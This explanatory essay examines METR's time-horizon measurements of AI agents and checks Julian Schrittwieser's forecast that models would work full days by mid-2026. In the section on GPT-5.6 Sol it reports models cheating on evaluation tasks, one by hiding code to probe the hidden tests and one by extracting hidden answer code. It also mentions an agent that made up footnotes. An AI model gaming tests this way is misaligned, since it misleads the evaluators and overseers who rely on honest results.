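# Julian Schrittwieser's projection, from METR time-horizon data, that AI would work full days on its own by mid-2026

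## March 2025: how METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete

Julian Schrittwieser is a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and previously worked at Google DeepMind on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, programs that mastered Go and other games. In the September 2025 essay "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", Schrittwieser predicted that AI models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026.

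Most of the data behind the prediction came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2022 as the evaluation team of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and it became independent in December 2023. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release.

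In March 2025, METR proposed measuring AI progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in full. Progress is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Models tend to fail most of a benchmark at first and later solve nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. After that, the benchmark can't distinguish a good model from a better one. So no single scale could compare GPT-2, a text-completion model from 2019, with the agents of 2025. David Rein, one of the co-authors, says in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that the project was an attempt to find a vertical axis for the graph of AI progress.

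### The tasks, and the people METR timed

The task suite had 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One nine-minute HCAST task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours. Nominally, the tasks in the suite take up to about 30 hours, though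 Rein describes the hardest as taking people six to ten.

Nearly all the tasks involve software. Rein says this is because the dangers METR worries about most involve programming, hacking and AI research, because AI developers concentrate on the same areas, and because a computer can check the answers.

To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR paid skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, with their screens and audio recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. On HCAST, roughly 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes. A task's human time is the geometric mean of its successful attempts, which is the nth root of the n times multiplied together. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the human time is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average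 is 75. Rein argues for this method because some people take many times longer than others, and one slow attempt shouldn't dominate the figure. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, estimated in a note for METR (2026) that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

Some of the human times are uncertain. The calculation excludes failed attempts, and Kwa accepts that counting them properly would increase the estimated task lengths. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the times themselves.

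The length of a task also depends on who does it. The contractors were good programmers but new to each problem, so a "one-hour task" in METR's sense is one that takes a capable newcomer an hour. In a small experiment on METR's own code, contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long to resolve issues as the staff who maintained the code. Writing simple comments across ten files took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor around an hour and a half, and the models failed this task in all 30 runs. Across the experiment, the models' success fitted the contractors' times far better than the maintainers'.

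Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised a more basic worry about measuring difficulty by time. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving an easy differential equation both take a couple of minutes if you know how, but most people would call the equation harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models already answer science questions that few people can, but still fail at errands. Task length is supposed to capture something closer to the number of actions someone has to string together. This is speculative, as Rein said, but it explains why METR would use time as the measure.

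### From scores to a time horizon

Each model then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, through a simple program that let it run Python code and type commands. Software scored the results, and the team converted every score into a pass or a fail. On RE-Bench, a pass meant matching the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on the problem. Pass/fail scoring gives no credit for partial progress. With partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, would have had a horizon of nearly two hours instead of 59 minutes, though Kwa and colleagues think the partial-credit figure is too generous.

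Success falls steadily as tasks get longer. In its announcement, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the organisation reported that the models of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours. To turn this pattern into one number per model, the team fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure. If $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ the human time, then

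$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

The left side is the log-odds of success. The number $a$ reflects how capable the model is, and $b$ is how much the log-odds drop each time the task doubles in length. At $p = 0.5$ the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so $\log_2 t = a/b$, and

$$t_{50} = 2^{a/b}$$

This is the 50% time horizon: the human time of tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. (The paper writes the same curve with the horizon itself as one of the two fitted numbers. It also gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.)

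If a model has a 60-minute horizon and $b = 0.7$, its log-odds of success on a 15-minute task, which is two halvings shorter, are 1.4. That is odds of about 4 to 1, or a success rate of 80%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.4 and the success rate is about 20%. At eight hours it is about 11%. These figures are close to the real ones for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes.

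The trend depends heavily on the curve. *How to game the METR plot* recovered the same trend without data on which tasks each model had passed, using only each model's overall accuracy and the spread of task lengths, with $b$ fixed at 0.7 for all models. The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found this assumption to be wrong between about two and 30 minutes.

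### Why 50%

METR used a 50% success rate, a strange standard for useful work, because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly, as Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. In the formula with $b = 0.7$, success falls from 50% to 49% when a task is about 4% longer, but from 99% to 98% only when the task is twice as long. An error of one percentage point in the success rate therefore hardly changes the 50% horizon but changes the 99% horizon by a factor of two.

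Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Almost none of those tasks could be broken, because if 2% were, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

METR also computed an 80% horizon, originally to check the trend. It isn't really a separate measurement from the 50% horizon, because both come from the same curve of success rate against task length, which two fitted numbers determine. A model that improves on long tasks, which it usually fails, can get a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon.

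The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of completing any one of them can be much higher or lower. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its current figures, breaks down the results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

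### A horizon is not a running time

The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long tasks take humans, as an indication of difficulty. The time the model takes does not enter the calculation. Many people think an eight-hour horizon means that a model can run unattended for eight hours, a mistake Kwa put first in a long list of misunderstandings. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in a few hours, or fail it just as quickly.

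Running all night also doesn't show that an agent has a long time horizon. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times because the problems could be split among a thousand people. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault. Schrittwieser's phrase about models working autonomously for full days is very easy to misread as a claim about how long the models run, but the measurements behind it are all of how long tasks take humans.

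### What METR found

GPT-2 could answer 40% of the single-step questions, and the team assigned it zero on everything longer. Its horizon is a matter of seconds, and Kwa later wrote that whether the true figure is half a second or three makes little difference to the trend. By late 2023 horizons were in minutes:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes |
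| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fitted a straight line, which assumes exponential growth. The doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data at that level) of 171 to 249 days. At that rate, the horizon slightly more than triples each year. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days.

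METR's researchers trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy four-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope barely changes. Kwa describes the usual error in an individual horizon as about a factor of two in either direction.

The table suggests a doubling time shorter than seven months. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months. The paper's fit to the 2024 models gives a doubling time of 104 days, but Kwa and colleagues warned against extrapolating from so few models. They suspected that developers had begun training models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions, and they couldn't tell whether the gains from this would continue or were a one-time improvement. The NeurIPS conference version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete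 Long Software Tasks* (2025), added OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of around 110 minutes, and still said only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024".

### Extending the line to a month

The paper also projected when AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. That is eight doublings beyond o1. At the 218 days per doubling that Kwa and colleagues used for this illustration, those doublings would take 4.8 years, until late 2029. Their 80% interval ran from late 2028 to early 2031. Using the faster recent trend, they put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028.

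Month-long tasks are so far beyond the starting horizon that the starting level has little effect on when AI is projected to complete them. Halving every horizon would delay that date by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

The interval covers only noise in the past data. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty is about whether the growth rate will change and whether the results carry over to real tasks. Growth could slow if developers run out of computing power to add, or speed up once AI does much of the work of AI research, which they thought likely when horizons reached tens of hours. Their test tasks are also tidier than real ones. Software can score them, they involve no other people, their surroundings don't change, and few of them penalize a single mistake. The team rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". The tasks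 averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Each extra point went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. However, models were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which is the paper's best evidence that the trend is not just a product of tidy tasks.

An error in the starting level matters much more when projecting an eight-hour horizon than a month-long one, because eight hours is only three doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes. The horizon would reach eight hours in late November 2026 if each doubling took 212 days, or in the first week of January 2026 if each took 104. An error of a factor of two in the starting level, which is normal for these measurements, would move either date by one doubling time.

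## September 2025: from METR's trend to an eight-hour working day

Schrittwieser published "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" on 27 September 2025, when many commentators were calling AI a bubble. In the X post announcing it, Schrittwieser wrote of being "often surprised by how unaware of current AI progress public discussions are". Most of the short essay is about two graphs.

Schrittwieser opens with the early weeks of Covid-19. By his account, anyone who extended the case numbers could see a pandemic coming, while politicians and journalists still treated it as a remote or local problem. He thinks people now make the same mistake with AI. They see a model make programming errors and conclude that models will never program well, or they notice little difference between two releases and conclude that progress has stopped.

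The comparison with an epidemic shows why the present level of something that keeps doubling is a poor guide to its level next year, but not how long the doubling will last. Infections grow exponentially because each infected person infects others, and the growth ends when people stay at home or become immune. Nobody has an equally firm explanation for METR's trend, so the argument has to rest on the data.

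Schrittwieser started from METR's original graph, on which the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% time horizon of about an hour. By September 2025 that model was seven months old, and METR had estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. If the trend had held, the best models would now have a horizon of about two hours. On METR's updated graph, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Schrittwieser concluded that the newer models were slightly above the trend.

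This check is decent evidence that growth hadn't stopped, which was Schrittwieser's main point, but poor evidence about how fast it was. GPT-5 came out in early August, only about five and a half months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, a seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of about 1 hour 41 minutes by then, and a four-month doubling time predicts about two and a half hours. GPT-5's horizon was closer to the second prediction, but a single horizon estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

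He then addressed the objection that software is a special case because engineers at AI companies know it best. He responded by citing GDPval, a test OpenAI had released two days earlier with tasks from 44 occupations. Newer models did better on that test too, and the best one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, nearly matched experienced professionals. Schrittwieser praised OpenAI for publishing a test on which a competitor's model scored highest.

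From these two graphs he drew three predictions:

- By mid-2026, models will be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)".
- Before the end of 2026, at least one model will match human experts across many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

Schrittwieser called this a relatively conservative extrapolation, and added that extending straight lines on graphs predicts the future better than most experts do, even those in the relevant field. He gave no forecasting record to support that claim. The projected date also depends on which trend is extended. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon, a seven-month doubling time reaches eight hours nine months later than a four-month doubling time does.

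In a later forecast, an expert's adjustment improved on extending the trend in a straight line, but was too small. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, in January 2026, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, but by early March thought even that much too conservative.

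### The arithmetic behind mid-2026

Schrittwieser didn't show how he got from the graph to a date. If the best model at time $t_0$ has a horizon of $h_0$ hours, and the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it reaches eight hours at

$$t = t_0 + d\,\log_2\frac{8}{h_0}$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. The last row below applies the same formula to an 80% horizon.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
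|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50% horizon of 1 hour (February 2025) | 3 | November 2026 | August 2026 | February 2026 |
| GPT-5, 50% horizon of 2 h 17 min (August 2025) | 1.8 | late August 2026 | about 1 July 2026 | mid-March 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 80% horizon of 15 minutes (February 2025) | 5 | January 2028 | August 2027 | October 2026 |

Mid-2026 follows from GPT-5's horizon and a doubling time of about six months. Schrittwieser called the projection "conservative", although six months is a little faster than the seven-month doubling time he cited. The word makes sense if he was comparing the projection with the faster recent trend, because a four-month doubling time gives March 2026.

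A doubling time of seven months instead of six would make little practical difference to users. At seven months, the horizon on 1 July 2026 would be about 6 hours 40 minutes. Given the typical slope of METR's success curve, a model with that horizon would complete about 45% of eight-hour tasks instead of 50%.

The prediction also extended the trend only a short way. If GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, the best models' horizon had doubled some twelve times in six years, and Schrittwieser needed fewer than two more doublings. That is a much safer extrapolation than METR's own projection to month-long tasks.

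### What "full days" could mean

The arithmetic above assumes that a model "works for a full day" when it has a 50% time horizon of eight hours. A forecast about Anthropic's predictions on Redwood Research's blog makes this meaning explicit. It says that by early 2027 AI systems would succeed "more often than not" at tasks that would take a full working day for a skilled research engineer without much context on the task. Schrittwieser's sentence doesn't mention a success rate or how long the work would take a person.

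Most readers would probably take "work full days on its own" to mean that you can give a model a day's work and expect it to finish. METR's data didn't support a projection that this would happen by mid-2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time, and that horizon would have had to double roughly every three months to reach eight hours by then. Even 80% is a low standard for an employee. With a success curve of the same shape, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time, and only tasks of about five minutes 99% of the time.

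Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, blurs this distinction. It describes the trend as the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete on their own", but the horizons it lists are close to METR's figures for 50% success.

A day's work can also consist of many short tasks, which are easier for a model than one long task. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would complete a half-hour task about 94% of the time. In a day of sixteen such tasks, it would fail about one on average, and whether that counts as working autonomously depends on whether anyone notices the failure. If failures were independent, the model would complete all sixteen tasks on roughly two days in five.

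Read literally, the sentence means that a model runs for eight hours with nobody watching, which METR's horizons don't measure. A chart in an Anthropic presentation, which AI Engineer (2026) reproduced from its developer conference, avoids this misreading by labeling its axis "Task duration (time for a human)".

The September 2025 data could therefore support a projection of a 50% horizon of about eight hours, on software tasks like METR's, around the middle of 2026 or a few months later.

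### The October interview and a response

In October 2025 Schrittwieser discussed the essay on Matt Turck's MAD Podcast. The episode opens with his remark "We're not seeing any slowdown", and the two went on to discuss reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error from rewards, and whether AI could win a Nobel Prize.

In his summary of the episode, Turck, the host, mentions task lengths doubling every three to four months. That figure is his, and the only doubling time in the essay is METR's seven months. At Turck's rate, starting from GPT-5, task lengths would reach eight hours between late January and mid-March 2026. Schrittwieser either left himself a margin of several months or wasn't using that rate.

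Learning Library's *AI's Exponential Rise Defies Bubble Narrative*, a video commentary from the same month, responded to both the essay and the interview. According to its transcript, the commentator agreed with Schrittwieser on nearly everything. He recounted Schrittwieser's comparison with "move 37", which AlphaGo played against a Go master in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder until it helped win the game. Schrittwieser expected something similar in science, perhaps a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize in 2027 or 2028.

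The commentator's main argument was that researchers inside AI companies see detailed measurements of progress, while outsiders see the mistakes of released products. This is a fair reason to take Schrittwieser seriously, but outsiders can't check those measurements, and he works for a company that gains when people expect rapid progress.

The response also shows how easily the meanings of "full days" can be confused. As evidence for the trend, the commentator cited a 30-hour run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 built a copy of the messaging program Slack, and a 60-hour run by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, though he added that METR measures how long the work would take a human. He also said that models had gone from 15-minute to two-hour tasks in seven months, which would be an eightfold increase. But the 15 minutes is probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, while the two hours is GPT-5's 50%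 horizon. Between the two models, the 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes to 137, a factor of 2.3.

### GDPval, and the prediction for the end of 2026

Schrittwieser's second prediction depends much more on the GDPval test than on METR. To build the test, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and private detectives.

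Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation and 1,320 in all. One task is to draw a stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

To score a model, another professional from the same occupation compares two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and one by the model, and picks the better or declares a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour. The published scores cover only 220 of the tasks, with nine comparisons per task for each model. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because Grok's output occasionally referred to Grok by name.

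Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. Counting ties in the models' favour makes them look slightly closer to professionals than they were. If graders called 10% of pairs a tie, two equally good workers would each score 55%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, shows only wins by default on its page about the test.

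The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, nearly a full working day. The GDPval results don't show that models could already do a day's work about half the time in September 2025, when METR's best horizon was just over two hours, because the two tests have different standards of success. METR's software checks whether the result works, while a GDPval grader only decides whether it is at least as good as what one professional produced. The seven hours is also based on the professionals' estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

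Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did best on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. When they told GPT-5 to check its files for visual faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Schrittwieser had noticed that OpenAI's models seemed to be levelling off on the graph, and attributed this to GPT-5 being a consumer product. The gain from better formatting gives his explanation some support, since part of GPT-5's deficit was easy to fix.

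Patwardhan and colleagues describe the improvement in OpenAI's models on GDPval as "roughly linear", rather than exponential as the video commentator said. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says in one place that performance more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and in another that it more than tripled. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* attributes the discrepancy to the choice of metric.

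A linear rise is compatible with METR's trend. On METR's curve, when a model succeeds at about half the tasks of a given length, doubling its horizon raises its success rate on those tasks by about 17 percentage points, so steady doubling produces a fairly straight line for a while. GDPval is good evidence that models were improving outside software, but it can't be used to estimate a doubling time, because many other kinds of progress would produce the same line.

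By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of comparisons with professionals, a result that Arora (2025) examined in *GDPVAL*. Even if four in ten comparisons had been ties, the model would have won more often than it lost. So on the test Schrittwieser used, his second prediction came true a year early.

This may not amount to matching experts "across many industries", because in GDPval the model gets the full context in one message and has one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need conversation with other people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and they found that models did worse with less context. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach.

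Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) goes further and treats GDPval as a failed guide to job automation. Models reached parity with human professionals within months of its release, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. It argues that most benchmarks share this problem because they need tidy tasks with clear endings so that researchers can run them quickly and often.

The economic part of this criticism was premature, because four months of muted effects is weak evidence. Patwardhan and colleagues had pointed out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they intended GDPval to measure what models can do before AI is widely adopted.

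Better evidence comes from three pieces of real work from Epoch that the article's author gave to AI agents. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions came out wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article that still needed rewriting from scratch after about forty comments. In the last task, which takes a person about two hours, ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into the newsletter's publishing system and made up the footnotes. The author estimated that AI wouldn't have an even chance of being able to do each task until some point between late 2027 and early 2029. One person ran these tests and spent less than an hour on each attempt, so they can't replace a benchmark. But copying an article doesn't take expertise, and a model that fails at it can't yet take over a job that includes it.

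Newer scores on the GDPval tasks no longer compare models with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models against each other with Elo ratings, as in chess. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are tied. Claude Opus 5, from July, had 1730. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would win about 69% of comparisons with this model, which is two months older. The scale fixes a DeepSeek model at 1600 and includes no human professionals, so its ratings can't be converted into a score against human experts.

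## October 2025 to summer 2026: the eight-hour mark is passed, at 50% success

The first measurements after Schrittwieser's essay showed no sign of a speed-up. On 30 September 2025, three days after the essay appeared, METR added Claude Sonnet 4.5 to its graph at about two hours, slightly below GPT-5. In November, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and called the result on-trend. The estimate was a little low for a projection of eight hours by mid-2026, since doubling every six months from GPT-5's level would have brought the horizon to nearly three and a half hours by November.

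Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, more than made up the difference. METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa, in the note for METR on the method's limits, wrote of having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### A new task suite and a faster trend

The interval was wide because the suite had few tasks that Opus 4.5 couldn't do. On 29 January 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR now estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a narrower interval of about three to 12 hours. However, METR had timed people on only five of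 the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

The new suite also changed the results for older models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The lower start and higher end made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration is a change in what the suite measures. Kwa also passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if the estimates for long tasks are systematically wrong.

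This revision made Schrittwieser's prediction easier to meet. If the horizon doubles every seven months from GPT-5's revised figure, it reaches eight hours in April 2026 instead of late August.

### Claude Opus 4.6 passes eight hours

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a horizon of about six hours. On 20 February 2026, METR published an estimate of 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Less than two weeks later, it found a mistake in its calculation and lowered the figure to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

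METR (2026) explains the mistake in a research note. The program that fitted each model's success curve used regularization, which here penalized steep curves and made every curve slightly too flat. Opus 4.6 succeeded on most of the suite, so its flatter curve fell to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Even the corrected figure depends heavily on judgment calls. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these problems, and the note suggests that the difference may simply result from a few tasks carrying so much weight.

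The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon for better results. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve could be much steeper. A version that gave all models the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and it implies a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. Errors in the human times probably raise the estimate too, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be too high. A rough correction for this reduces the standard estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes.

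Opus 4.6's time horizon in February may have been well past eight hours or only about eight. In an interview quoted by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

Counting solved tasks doesn't require the curve. The suite had 19 software tasks with human completion times above eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. This is good evidence that the model could do some work of this length, though most of the human times are estimates.

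### Running out of long tasks

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated a longer horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported. This was the first model whose whole interval lay above eight hours. METR added the result to its graph on 8 May and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

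Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, and none takes much over 30. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, its failures no longer show at what task length its success rate drops, and the upper limit of the estimate becomes guesswork. Lee points out that this saturation makes the confidence intervals much wider.

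More long tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR would find many experienced programmers willing to do it, since they might have to quit their jobs for a task lasting weeks.

Cotra wonders whether time horizons make sense at such lengths. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split among several people, but a month-long project can usually be divided into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, a model that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

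METR's graph also omits some of the best models. By mid-2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

The next attempt at measurement failed for a different reason. METR (2026) reported on 26 June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent program. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

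METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

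Other models cheated too, though Sol was an extreme case. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's review of the models available in February and March found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. METR counts the cheating it catches as failure, so only undetected cheating inflates the published horizons.

### Is 50% enough?

A horizon above eight hours sounds like mastery of eight-hour tasks, but the improvement behind it can be small. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% success and 63 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve. The log-odds fall by $\ln 4$ between the 80% horizon and the 50% horizon, so the fall for each doubling of task length is

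$$b = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(870/63)} \approx 0.366$$

with both horizons in minutes. An eight-hour task is 0.86 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, which gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.366 \times \log_2\frac{14.5}{8} \approx 0.31, \qquad p \approx 58\%$$

The table applies the same calculation to the corrected figures in METR's data file, as Metavert lists them. (By October the upper limit for Opus 4.6 had moved from 66 hours to about 61.)

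| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | Implied success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min | 44% |
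| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h | 65% |

Opus 4.6's horizon was twice GPT-5.2's, but on eight-hour tasks it succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.2. Their horizons at 80% success were nearly equal.

In May 2026, after the Mythos result had set off alarm online, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He also rejected the idea that Mythos had "broken" the graph, since the existing tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success.

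He is right that the suite can still measure horizons at 80% success. The best 80% horizon as of mid-2026 was Mythos's 3.1 hours, and its interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours is well within the suite's range. The same curve puts Mythos's 95% horizon at about 27 minutes. That figure is uncertain because the curve fits short tasks poorly, and METR found in its note that other reasonable curves can give recent models 80% horizons up to twice as long.

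One reply is that reliability is improving exponentially too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes in February 2025, so by April 2026 the best figure had grown about twelvefold, or doubled roughly every four months. This is approximate because the two figures come from different versions of the suite. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. But that's little help to someone who needs 95% reliability today, and METR can't yet test whether the trend holds at 99%.

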